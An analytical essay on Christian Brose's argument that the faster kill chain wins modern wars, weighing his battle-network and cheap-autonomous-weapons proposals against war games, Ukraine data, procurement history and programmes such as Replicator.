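# Christian Brose's kill chain argument: understand, decide, act

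## Brose's argument that the faster kill chain wins

In US military jargon, a kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a force finds a target and acts on it. Christian Brose, a former Senate official who is now an executive at the weapons company Anduril, built a theory of war on the concept in his book *The Kill Chain* (2020). T. X. Hammes (2021), in a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, summarises Brose's thesis as the claim that the side with the fastest and most effective kill chain will win a modern war, and that the United States is not investing accordingly. Brose wants American forces to link their sensors and weapons into networks run largely by software. These networks would include many cheap autonomous machines, which can navigate or recognise a target without step-by-step human direction, alongside a few expensive ships and aircraft.

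Brose started in government as a speechwriter for Secretaries of State Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice. He advised Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2014, then was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2018, while McCain chaired it. According to *Witness Biographies* (2020), a congressional handout, he managed the staff who oversee the Pentagon's programmes and led work on four annual defence bills. C4ISRNET's *McCain's staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm, Anduril* reported that he left in September 2018, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) says he became Anduril's head of strategy that December. CEPA, a think tank, lists him as the company's president and chief strategy officer.

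The dates matter because Anduril sells what Brose recommends. He presented the first version of the argument in August 2018, while still on the committee's staff, in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan circle of current and former security officials. David Ignatius's column *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers* (2018) reported its main points, which were that the United States relies on a few exquisite systems (very capable, expensive and hard to replace) and needs large numbers of cheap, expendable, autonomous ones. Brose adapted the paper into a Foreign Affairs article, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2019), but by then he worked for Anduril. He was still there when the book came out in 2020 and when the Hoover Institution published his essay *Moneyball Military* (2023). Anduril's main product when he joined was Lattice, software that combines surveillance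 tools, mesh networking and AI, and it resembles a small version of the network he wants the Pentagon to buy. He made the core of the argument before he took the job, though only four months before. Readers of the later texts, which call for the government to buy such systems in bulk, have reason to keep his employer in mind.

### Three steps, six steps and Boyd's loop

Brose's kill chain has three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking an action that creates an effect in pursuit of an objective. (Edgar Palomino gives this definition, from page 3 of the book, in American University's *Book Review*.) Closing the kill chain means completing all three steps before the target moves, hides or strikes first.

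US forces usually count six steps in the kill chain: find (detect something that may be a target), fix (establish what and where it is), track (keep following it), target (choose a weapon and get permission to use it), engage (use the weapon) and assess (look again to see whether it worked). The Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, charts these steps in *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023). An older, more general model by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, describes decisions as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Brose's three steps line up roughly with these two models as follows.

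| Brose | Six-step model | Boyd's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Find, fix, track | Observe, orient |
| Decide | Target | Decide |
| Act | Engage | Act |
| No step | Assess | Return to observe |

Brose's three steps are easier to remember than Boyd's four (observe, orient, decide, act), but "understand" names only the result of interpretation and leaves out how it can go wrong. In Boyd's "orient" step, people interpret what they have seen based on their training and expectations, so two officers looking at the same screen can reach different conclusions.

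The bigger loss is the check on results. A commander who does not know whether the first missile hit must risk either firing a second at wreckage or leaving a live target alone. Boyd's model has no separate step for this either, but it is a loop, so whoever acts then observes again. A proposal in Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, goes further and would build decision-making around an active search for one's own prediction errors. A generous reader can treat assessment as the start of the next round of understanding, and Brose's stress on outcomes suggests he would agree, but his three steps do not require it.

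The term "kill chain" also suggests more killing than Brose's definition requires. Hammes describes the chain as running from locating an enemy target to killing it, but Brose's definition requires only an effect, so jamming an enemy's radar completes one side's kill chain while breaking the other's. In the Foreign Affairs article, he writes that technology will alter how militaries shoot "both literally and figuratively", and he expects cyberattacks, jamming and other attacks on software to matter at least as much as attacks on hardware.

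What matters is therefore speed relative to the opponent. Daniel Sukman (2021), in another review titled *The Kill Chain*, takes Brose to mean that the outcome of a war with China or Russia would depend on keeping one's own kill chain intact while breaking the opponent's. Chinese doctrine calls the latter systems destruction warfare. In a talk summarised by CNA (2021), a research organisation, Brose applied the idea to deterrence, arguing that an opponent who expects to lose the capacity to sense, decide and act has less reason to start a war.

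### Where the minutes go

To use invented figures, suppose a mobile missile launcher stops for 20 minutes and then drives off. The force hunting it needs 12 minutes to understand what its sensors have picked up, 10 to decide what to do, and 8 to get a weapon to the spot. The whole process takes 30 minutes, so the weapon arrives 10 minutes after the launcher has left.

With the same weapon, cutting understanding to 3 minutes and deciding to 4 reduces the total to 15 minutes, with five to spare. Both cuts are necessary, because the chain takes 21 minutes with faster understanding alone and 24 with faster deciding alone. The familiar remedy, a faster weapon, would not be enough. One that flies twice as fast arrives in 4 minutes and reduces the total to 26, and even one that arrived instantly would be too late, at 22 minutes.

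The numbers were deliberately chosen to make the slow steps the ones Brose wants to shorten, but he does think those steps take the most time. In his CNA talk, he called making sense of the world quickly enough to be useful a far more pressing problem than matching rivals' firepower. He also points to Russian forces in Ukraine after 2014, which he says could hit a target with rockets within minutes of a drone first spotting it.

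The calculation also depends on the object being a launcher. If it was a fuel lorry or an inflatable decoy, the 15-minute chain only leads to a strike on the wrong target sooner, and some of the 12 minutes of slow understanding may have been spent checking the target again. A faster chain is an advantage only if the share of mistakes does not grow with speed, and the timings do not show whether it does.

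### The battle network

Brose proposes saving those minutes with a battle network, meaning all the sensors, communications, people, software and weapons that together carry out kill chains. The launcher example can also show how such a network would work.

Many sensors are watching, most of them cheap. Brose expects satellites to be mass-produced and replaced every few years, like mobile phones. One satellite detects a vehicle, and a small drone goes for a closer look. Software on the drone analyzes the images and sends a short message giving the position of a probable launcher, instead of an hour of video. At present, people do most of this work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, interviewed Brose when the book appeared. In Clark's *Transcript* (2020), Brose says tens of thousands of people in the US military process and distribute sensor data.

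The message then travels through whatever links are working. Brose thinks that hub-and-spoke networks, in which everything passes through a central point, will not survive a war, because an enemy need only destroy the hub. He wants a mesh, where each machine can pass data to its neighbours and the network can rearrange itself around losses. Suppose a force has five sensors, three command posts and four weapons. If every sensor can reach every post and every post can direct every weapon, there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 routes from detection to action, and the loss of one post leaves 40. With a single headquarters there are 20 routes, and one strike removes them all. The Mitchell Institute makes the same point in its chart, without the figures, and adds that a network with many possible routes is harder for an enemy to predict.

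The decision and the action come last. Software can work out which weapons are within reach and propose one, and a commander decides. The weapon might be an army missile, a navy aircraft or a jammer belonging to neither service, since in principle the network can use weapons from any service.

American forces did not work this way when Brose wrote, and may still not. Justin Lynch, who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes networks that are isolated from one another, and kill chains that often fail to connect and are slow when they do. Brose blames organisation as much as technology. In Brookings' *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), a webinar transcript, he complains that the regional commands are responsible for the military problem while the army, navy and air force control the means of solving it. His fairly modest technical remedy is for the government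 to define the interfaces and general architecture, as a few large companies did for the commercial internet, and let firms compete to build systems that fit them.

One weakness of the design is that a mesh still depends on radio links, which an opponent will jam. A machine with onboard processing can keep operating when it is cut off, but without new orders. Clark suggested that American officers' habit of improvising within a commander's intent would be an advantage here. Brose agreed, and added that the US military would have to relearn much of that habit.

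### Why he counts networks and not platforms

A platform is a single vehicle that carries sensors or weapons, such as a fighter jet or an aircraft carrier. Brose complains that the Pentagon treats modernisation as buying a better version of each platform. In the launcher example, the better jet corresponds to the faster weapon, which still arrives after 26 minutes. Even an excellent jet has few targets to shoot at without a working link to a sensor. In his *Testimony of Christian Brose* to a House subcommittee in 2023, he added that large platforms depend on bases, satellites, communications and supply lines that American planners have assumed no enemy could reach.

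Brose would measure what a group of systems achieves together. In *Moneyball Military*, he suggests measures such as how much sensor coverage a force can keep over an area, and for how long. He told Clark that the Pentagon should set aside some money each year and let old and new systems compete for it on specific military problems. One test would be how long they take to close kill chains.

Brose still sees uses for old platforms. He said in the same interview that the best battle network could consist entirely of existing systems used in new ways. At Brookings, he said he expected the United States to need aircraft carriers for many years, but he wanted to see how one or two carriers would compare with a large stock of ground-based missiles in a realistic scenario.

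Brose's argument is weak on measurement. According to Hammes, Brose would judge a proposal on whether it improves the kill chain's speed, accuracy and effectiveness. Speed is by far the easiest to score in a yearly contest. Testing accuracy requires realistic decoys and civilians, and someone has to check the results afterwards, a step that the three-part chain leaves out.

### One person, many machines

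Brose calls today's unmanned aircraft "pretty exquisitely manned", because each one needs crews to fly it remotely and analysts to study the data it collects. He wants to reverse the ratio, so that one person directs many machines. Palomino reports that Brose expects this to happen for the first time in history, partly because no military can hire enough analysts to keep up as sensors multiply.

Brose calls this arrangement "human command, machine control", a term he credits to Clark and Dan Patt. People set the aims and limits, and machines carry out the tasks. He prefers the term to the Pentagon's "manned-unmanned teaming", which he thinks implies that the two are equals. He describes autonomy as a relationship in which a superior delegates a task to a subordinate after testing whether the subordinate can do it, much as officers already do with soldiers. In Lynch's reading of the book,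 however, leaders command machines that in turn guide lower-ranking people, the way Uber's software directs its drivers.

The timing example shows that several simultaneous targets would strain the person making the decisions. Suppose that three launchers stop at the same moment. The network completes the "understand" step for all three within 3 minutes, but one officer decides on them in turn, taking 4 minutes each, and each weapon takes 8 minutes to arrive. The strikes arrive after 15, 19 and 23 minutes, too late to hit the third launcher. To hit it, the officer would have to decide faster, approve all three strikes together, or set rules beforehand and let software apply them. Any of these leaves less human attention for each target, which the ratio of people to machines does not measure.

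The book also says little about who these people would be. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official on the Brookings panel, wanted more on recruiting and managing a smaller force whose members would each matter more. Brose conceded the point and said he had deliberately avoided the subject because it would have needed its own book.

Other critics doubt how much of war a kill chain can explain. Hammes finds strategy, resources and training missing from Brose's argument. Sukman objects that Brose asks for more drones and AI without an operational concept, a tested plan for how forces would use them. Lynch thinks Brose confuses destroying targets with achieving political aims. Lynch writes that if the United States had built Brose's military in the 1990s, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even more quickly in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes.

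This objection seems right if "the faster kill chain wins" is taken as a law of war, but Brose claims less than that when pressed. He told the Brookings audience that the contest with China goes far beyond the military and that other tools of power may matter more. He asks American forces only to deny China control of the western Pacific, not to regain control themselves. Minutes matter more in that task than they did in Iraq because, in his view, the United States can no longer expect six months to assemble its forces before the fighting starts.

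## The historical cases and war games behind the argument

Brose's history starts from the Gulf War of 1991, which the United States had roughly six months to prepare for. Precision-guided weapons disabled Iraq's command system, satellite navigation let American tanks cross open desert and surprise the Republican Guard, and the ground fighting took about 100 hours. According to Military Strategy Magazine, strategists saw this as proof of a "revolution in military affairs", a change in technology so large that existing ways of fighting stop working. Brose thinks the revolution was real but that the United States failed to carry it out.

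### The forecast of 1993

The idea originated with Soviet theorists before the war. From the mid-1970s, they expected precision weapons, wide-area sensors and computerised command to transform warfare, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA. They called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex, which is close to what Brose means by a battle network. The Americans had the better technology, but Adamski argues in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that the Soviets understood its importance first and that the Pentagon took almost a decade to agree.

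Brose's book opens with a forecast from 1993 that Palomino calls stunningly accurate. The date and content fit a memo by Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and whose staff had followed the Soviet writings. Marshall speculated that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". In *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, quoted by Lawrence (2025), he recommended searching for changes in doctrine, operating concepts and organisation while the country faced no large threat, rather than asking for a particular weapon.

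Brose writes in the Foreign Affairs article that Washington instead squandered hundreds of billions of dollars on newer versions of old platforms and on technical miracles that never arrived. Diplomatic Courier repeats his example of the F-22 and F-35, the most advanced American fighters, which could not share data, so their pilots had to pass targeting information to each other by voice.

Whether this amounts to a missed revolution depends partly on when the revolution was due. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution*, Marshall told the Senate in the mid-1990s that the change might take "twenty to fifty years", or until some time between about 2015 and 2045. Many analysts expected it sooner, and thought advanced militaries would fight long-distance duels between rival reconnaissance-strike complexes. CSBA's *Precision Strike* says this did not happen. Brose blames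 American complacency, but he also notes that the United States spent those decades fighting weaker opponents, against whom slow kill chains were good enough.

The Pentagon tried to build part of the network. In *Book Review*, Jonathan Wong of RAND (2020) describes a tactical radio on which the US military spent $6 billion between 1996 and 2011 before cancelling it without producing a single set. The Predator, which opened the era of drone warfare, cost the Air Force about half as much to develop and buy. Harris, which had lost the bid for the radio contract, spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious design. It had a working radio in 2008, and the Army and Marine Corps made it their standard.

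A radio, unlike a drone, is useful only if it works with whatever is at the other end. Each added service, vehicle or message type gives the designers more to agree on, test and keep compatible. Harris did well partly by attempting less, and its radio supports only a modest voice and data network, far short of the mesh Brose wants. The episode supports Brose's case for letting firms compete but weakens his claim that the money went to the wrong things, because this $6 billion went to the right thing and bought nothing. Niewood and Grant (2020) add in *Battle Networks* that nobody in the Pentagon is responsible for building kill chains that cross the services, an explanation they say Brose overlooks.

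### Rockets at Zelenopillya

Brose says Russia built what the Americans had only predicted. He describes how Russian troops without insignia, fighting in Ukraine in 2014, jammed Ukrainian drones, located units by their radio signals and hit them with rockets minutes later. Isegoria's *The Little Green Men could jam Ukrainian drones* (2022), a blog post, reproduces several of these passages. In one, Russian operatives ring a Ukrainian commander's mother and tell her that her son is badly wounded. She calls his mobile, and when he calls her back, the signal gives away his position and rockets kill him while he is still on the phone.

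That story is hard to check, but a larger strike from the same summer is better documented. At about 4:30 a.m. on 11 July 2014, rockets hit battalions from three Ukrainian brigades near Zelenopillya, a village nine kilometres from the Russian border. The barrage lasted about three minutes, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Russian Artillery Strike That Spooked The U.S. Army* (2017). Ukraine's defence ministry admitted to 19 dead and 93 wounded, other sources claimed up to 36 dead, and a survivor wrote that one battalion had lost almost everything. The evidence that the rockets came from Russian soil is circumstantial, though the institute finds it persuasive. The strike worried the US Army enough that it started a study of Russian methods.

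The three minutes are the length of the barrage, not the time between a drone's first sighting and the first rocket. Public accounts do not establish that interval, but one detail suggests it may have been long. *Russia's First Missile Attack* (2026), an anniversary article on a Ukrainian government site, reports that Russian drones had been watching the camp periodically and that the Ukrainians had shot one down before the strike that night. Because a camp stays in place, even the slow 30-minute chain in the launcher example would have been fast enough to hit it.

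The Zelenopillya strike therefore supports Brose's case for connecting sensors to weapons better than it supports his case for speed. Drones found the target and fairly old rocket launchers destroyed it, which is the mix of new sensors and existing weapons that he recommends. Other Russian strikes may well have been as quick as he says.

The Russian army impressed Brose with its kill chains in 2014, but its later record complicates his argument. In *Moneyball Military*, he calls its performance after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 catastrophic and puts much of the blame on corruption and a rotten institutional culture. That seems plausible, but neither cause is among his three steps.

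### War games against China

In the book's most widely quoted sentence, Brose says of American war games against China over the previous decade that "we have lost almost every single time." The Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog* describes how he thinks such a war would go. Many American ships and aircraft would start thousands of miles away, and China would attack them throughout the weeks they needed to arrive. Cyberattacks would slow their supplies. Lasers, jammers and missiles would disable satellites, while other missiles would hit aircraft on the ground and force the carriers to retreat.

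This is systems destruction warfare, in which a force attacks whatever connects the opponent's weapons and leaves many of the weapons alone. The earlier network with 60 routes from detection to action shows why this is attractive. Destroying four of its five sensors still leaves 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 routes, but jamming every link out of the command posts leaves none, though all four weapons still work. Even a mesh offers little protection against an attack that disables a whole layer at once, such as the satellites.

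Little about the war games is public. Brose told the Brookings audience about a briefing for senators around 2017, which the defence analyst David Ochmanek attended. He and McCain's staff arranged it to win support for steadier budgets and a different kind of force, and he remembers it as a "stark dose of reality" for those who came. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the services combine players' decisions with computer models of, for example, air combat. Outsiders do not have the scenarios, rules and scores for the games Brose refers to, so they cannot tell how often China won by a wide margin or what counted as winning.

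War games are much better at showing how a plan can fail than how likely it is to fail. If American players keep losing their aircraft on the same few runways, planners learn that relying on those runways is a weakness, even if they don't know the exact odds. The result depends on what the designers assume about warning time, allied bases and how often missiles hit, and games that share an assumption are not independent tests of it. Designers may also choose hard scenarios on purpose, because players learn little from an easy win.

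Published games have produced other results. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion failed in most games, though the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Someone judging by ship losses might still call that a defeat. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, calls recent games that end in a stalemate over Taiwan too optimistic and predicts a long war that favours China.

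Even if Brose's tally is accurate, it does not show that slow kill chains caused the defeats. Much of his description is about distance and exposed bases. Faster software would not get ships across the Pacific sooner, although it might help the forces already there survive. Brose proposes stationing many more missiles and autonomous machines in Asia before a war, and eventually building factories there to make replacements. Mitchell White replies in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* that defending those factories would require much of the dominance that Brose says the United States must learn to live without.

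### Reform before a defeat

If the games are even roughly right, the United States has to change without the shock of losing a war. Brose's article begins with Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who had taught himself military affairs. In *The Future of War*, published in 1898, Bloch predicted that smokeless powder and better rifles would overturn the accepted ways of fighting. He also thought the carnage would make war impossible, which Brose concedes was a large mistake.

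Bloch's case is a discouraging precedent for reformers. Europe's armies had 16 years to absorb his forecast, but in 1914 they still sent dense lines of infantry against machine guns.

Brose's hopeful example is Eisenhower's missile programme of the 1950s. As Lynch summarises the book, the administration picked exceptional and not necessarily nice people to build the first intercontinental ballistic missiles, gave them a clearly defined problem and let them choose their industrial partners aggressively. General Bernard Schriever, who led the work, is one of the book's heroes, along with Admiral William Moffett, who championed aircraft carriers between the world wars. Hammes thinks Brose's prescription of specific problems, long-serving leaders and bold experiments fits the historical record well. Brose also believes leaders change only when they fear something worse than change, and he presents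 China's military as that threat.

These cases show that peacetime reform is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often it works, because Brose chose successes and the tactical radio was also a peacetime project. It was also easier to put one person in charge of the missile than it would be for a battle network. Schriever had to produce a weapon that flew a certain distance and hit a target, whereas a battle network has to connect equipment that belongs to several services, each with its own budget and commanders. Brose himself calls the odds of failure "unsettlingly high" in the 2019 article, and allows that change may come only after an American defeat.

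### Testing the revolution in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since 2022 offers a better test than any war game. Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, argued in Military Times (2023) that it shows continuity with earlier wars. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting stock of tanks in 1943 (the figure exceeds 100 because factories kept replacing losses), and Britain lost 98 per cent in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people concluded at the time that the tank was obsolete, though many did after Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in 18 months.

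Biddle makes a similar comparison for artillery. He estimates that Ukrainian guns, helped by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, against three in the Second World War and two in the First. He calls this a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. He thinks the rise has stayed steady because armies adapt. Russia jammed the satellite guidance of American-supplied rockets, and soldiers on both sides spread out, dug in and hid.

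The evidence for the artillery trend is weaker than it looks. The figure of eight depends on Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85 per cent of them. The trend also has only three data points, with none between 1945 and 2022. They fit a steady rise, but they also fit decades of little change followed by a sudden jump when drones arrived.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reach a conclusion like Biddle's for air warfare. They argue that aircraft and air defences have competed to hide from and find each other since at least the 1960s, and that drones have joined this contest without ending it. Drones are vulnerable to jamming and missiles, and they need skilled crews and expensive supporting equipment. They test this argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. But their study covers large drones, weighing over 600 kilograms. The small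 first-person-view (FPV) drones now common in Ukraine, which a pilot wearing a video headset steers into the target, are a different and far cheaper kind of weapon.

In his Hoover essay, Brose concedes that heavy tank losses are nothing new and that tanks are not obsolete, and says that old and new weapons always evolve together. He focuses instead on how many of the losses involved cheap commercial technology. He adds that if sceptics have to go back to the First World War for a comparison, the future already looks much worse than anything American planners have prepared for. This is a good reply to Biddle, but it makes it harder to test Brose's 2019 prediction of a transformation as radical as the one Bloch foresaw. If a revolution can look like gradual evolution while it is happening, it is not obvious what evidence would count against one.

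The casualty figures for 2026 do support Brose's argument. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports a count from Ukraine's defence ministry, published in late October, that works out to about 1,000 a day. The ministry says it has video of every hit, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary. But this is still one side's count of the other's losses.

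The summary doesn't give drones' share of all Russian losses, but a minimum can be calculated from its numbers. On 22 October, Ukraine's General Staff reported 2,250 Russian casualties in a day, a record for the war. At that rate, Russia would have had 56,250 casualties in the first 25 days of October. Drones caused 27,829 casualties in those days, or 49 per cent of that deliberately inflated total. Russia presumably lost fewer people on most days, so the real share was probably well above half, provided that the two Ukrainian counts cover the same kinds of casualty. Three years earlier, Biddle had assumed that artillery caused 85 per cent of casualties.

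On the ground, the zone in which drones make movement deadly has grown from a couple of kilometres deep to 15, 20 or more, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kill Zone* (2026). Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls the change a "tactical warfare revolution", and "tactical" seems the right word. Biddle's trend has not held up, but his explanation has held up better. A 2024 report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes both sides jamming drones, stringing up nets against them and hunting their operators, much as Calcara and colleagues would expect.

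The war in Ukraine supports Brose's modest aim of denying an enemy control better than it supports his thesis that the faster side wins. Both armies can now find and hit a moving soldier quickly, and the main result is that neither can advance without terrible losses. Neither army yet has the force Brose has in mind, in which one person directs many machines. An FPV drone of the kind Fried describes still needs one pilot's full attention.

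## The case for many cheap weapons, tested by procurement and war

Brose's argument for cheap machines starts from what the United States can build. In his Hoover essay, he cites a reported US Navy estimate that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. In 2023 the navy wanted 66 attack submarines, had 49, and was getting slightly more than one new boat a year. Brose thought no increase in spending could fix this by 2027, the year American officials feared China might invade Taiwan, so he wanted weapons that factories could produce sooner.

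Large numbers would also make targeting harder for the enemy. Chinese planners would have far more to find if they faced a thousand small boats and aircraft instead of a dozen large ships, and using a good missile on any one of the small craft would be wasteful. The Americans could lose many machines without losing many people. The Pentagon calls such systems attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing a lot of them. Brose adds that the United States could give them to allies, and to Taiwan, much more easily than it could a warship.

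Over a long war, the argument depends on the cost exchange, which compares one side's cost to destroy a system with the other's cost to replace it. If a $2 million missile destroys a $200,000 drone, the side that lost the drone has lost $1.8 million less than its opponent. That advantage decides a war only between sides with similar resources. A much richer country can afford to lose on every exchange, and a country with the money for replacements still loses if its factories deliver them too late.

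### The missile and the car

Brose compares the JASSM-ER, a long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft, with a Tesla car. In 2022, the US Air Force asked for as many of the missiles as the production line could make, which was 525 a year at an average of $1.35 million each. A single Tesla factory was building 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each, so it made about as many cars in a day as the missile line could make missiles in a year. Brose doubts that the missile is more complex than the car and sees no good reason for it to cost 36 times as much.

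Complexity is only one reason why things are expensive. Tesla spreads the cost of its designs and tooling over hundreds of thousands of cars, while the missile has one main buyer. The missile also has to evade radar and work the first time after years in storage, even while an enemy jams its navigation. The two prices also cover different things. The missile's price is a budget request divided by the number ordered, so it includes the manufacturer's profit, whereas Brose takes the car's price from an article about Tesla's production costs.

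A narrower part of Brose's argument still holds. Small orders keep missile prices high, which in turn keeps orders small. Brose wants the government to break this cycle by buying far more of a simpler weapon.

Brose does not think the Pentagon's normal planning process can do this. It dates from the 1960s and can take nearly a decade, as officials define a weapon, fit it into a five-year plan and then ask Congress for the money. He would keep the process for warships and fighters and set up a separate system for cheap machines, missiles and software. Regional commands would describe a problem, and an office such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, would test rival products in front of the troops who would use them. A few winners would get large fixed-price contracts for a few years and then have to compete again. The forces would use up what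 they bought instead of maintaining it for decades. He suggested a budget in the tens of billions of dollars, on top of existing spending. Companies would pay for most of their own development, which suits firms with plenty of private capital, including Anduril.

### Cost per target

A cheap weapon can still be expensive to use. The expected cost of destroying a target is the weapon's price times the number of hits needed, divided by its chance of a hit. The example below uses the JASSM-ER's price for the expensive missile, and the other inputs are invented.

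| | Expensive missile | Cheap missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.35 million | $0.3 million |
| Chance of a hit | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hits needed | 1 | 2 |
| Average number fired per target | 1.25 | 5 |
| Expected cost per target | $1.69 million | $1.5 million |

The cheap missile costs less than a quarter as much to buy but saves only 11 per cent per target. If its chance of a hit fell to 0.35, it would cost $1.71 million per target and lose its advantage. Using it also means carrying five missiles into range for each target instead of one or two. If that costs $50,000 per missile in fuel, crews and wear, both options cost $1.75 million per target.

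The calculation assumes that the force fires one missile at a time, checks the result after each shot, and stops when the target is destroyed. A commander who cannot check, and who wants at least a 90 per cent chance of success, has to fire two of the expensive missiles or nine of the cheap ones, at a cost of $2.7 million either way.

Cheap missiles do much better against a defence that can run out of ammunition. Suppose the defender has 20 interceptors that never miss. An attacker who fires 25 expensive missiles spends about $34 million and gets five through, enough to destroy four targets at the hit rate in the table. The same money buys 112 cheap missiles, of which 92 get through and destroy about 18 targets. This is the best case for Brose's approach, and it requires the attacker to have all 112 ready at the same time.

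### Replicator

In August 2023, shortly before Brose's essay came out, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced a Pentagon initiative close to his plan. Called Replicator, it was meant to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), one aim was to make an opponent use expensive interceptors against much cheaper machines. Brose found the plan encouraging but thought its budget far too small.

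Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. If that had bought 4,000 systems, each would have cost an average of $250,000, including software and support. That is cheap compared with a JASSM-ER but far more than an FPV drone costs in Ukraine.

By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon seems to have fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes T. S. Allen, who ran the first phase, as saying that his team had supplied hundreds of drones by the time he left that summer and that thousands more were on contract. Officials declined to give figures, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

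Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, reply that the work was on schedule when they left office in January 2025 and that the Pentagon may have reached its goal since the deadline. They are defending their own programme, though they admit they cannot say whether it delivered on time or, if it did not, why. They also describe a chaotic budget process in which Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which largely froze spending at existing levels. This supports Brose's complaint that the normal process is too slow for cheap weapons, but a separate buying office would also have to wait for Congress to approve the money.

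The Pentagon kept the idea but changed who ran it, moving the original programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command and giving a second phase, devoted to shooting down small drones, to a joint task force. Its orders have since grown. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition held under a newer programme. That is a large order by American standards, but it would cover only about six months of Ukraine's losses in 2023, which an estimate Brose cites puts at 10,000 drones a month.

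The Pentagon's organisation is also moving towards what Brose asked for. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and Hegseth aims to establish it in October 2027.

### Drone wingmen

The Air Force is buying a much larger kind of autonomous machine, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, it chose General Atomics and Anduril over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build the first of these "collaborative combat aircraft". Anduril is still competing with Shield AI and Collins Aerospace to supply the software that will fly the aircraft (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*).

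The Air Force has not disclosed the price of the wingmen or the number on order. An official said they were meeting their cost target, roughly a third of the cost of an F-35. A recent F-35A cost about $82.5 million, so a wingman would cost about $27.5 million. For 2027 the Air Force requested nearly $1 billion to buy them, enough for 36 at most. In 2023 the Air Force secretary had talked of 1,000 to 2,000.

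At $27.5 million, a wingman is cheap for a fighter but costs as much as 20 JASSM-ERs. Commanders could accept losing some of them, especially since no pilot would die, but they could not use them up the way Ukrainian units use up small drones. Brose's essay puts both in the same cheap force, so "cheap" covers a very wide range of prices.

The wingman's range is also a problem. The Air Force puts its combat radius, the distance it can fly out, fight and return, at 700 nautical miles. Guam, the main American base in the region on US soil, is about twice that far from Taiwan. Without refuelling, the aircraft would need bases much closer to China and well within range of Chinese missiles.

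Mitchell White raised this problem more generally in The Strategy Bridge, complaining that Brose never connects his Silicon Valley remedies to the width of the oceans. White also likens Brose's plan for stationing forces in Asia in advance to the build-up before the Gulf War. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems have the range for the Pacific and can operate in its weather.

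Brose could reply that an army can scatter small machines over many sites, and that allies such as Japan are already where the fighting would be. This is reasonable for truck-mounted missiles and small drones, but less convincing for a jet that needs a runway. All of these weapons also still need fuel, storage and protection.

For 2027 the Air Force requested $1.4 billion to develop its wingman aircraft, more than it requested to buy them. CNAS's *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025) objects to the same imbalance across the Pentagon, where development spending has risen steadily since 2012 while spending on finished weapons has stayed roughly flat. It argues that this imbalance makes the force smaller, older and less capable, and may tempt China to attack before the new weapons arrive. It recommends buying more weapons already in production, such as the F-15EX fighter and ground-launched missiles.

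Brose can accept much of this. He also wants the government to spend on finished products, and CNAS wants cheap cruise missiles and drones to fill the gap. They are more likely to disagree when money is short. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if Congress refused an extra $350 billion. Brose's essay advised against paying for the new force out of the existing budget. If the Pentagon made those cuts and the drones came late, as Replicator's apparently did, the gap that worries CNAS would widen.

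### Munitions in the Iran war

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, showed how quickly a military can use up expensive weapons. In Washington that June, Brose said that US forces had fired "eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks" (Stassis, 2026, *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*). The Tomahawk is the navy's main long-range cruise missile for attacking targets on land.

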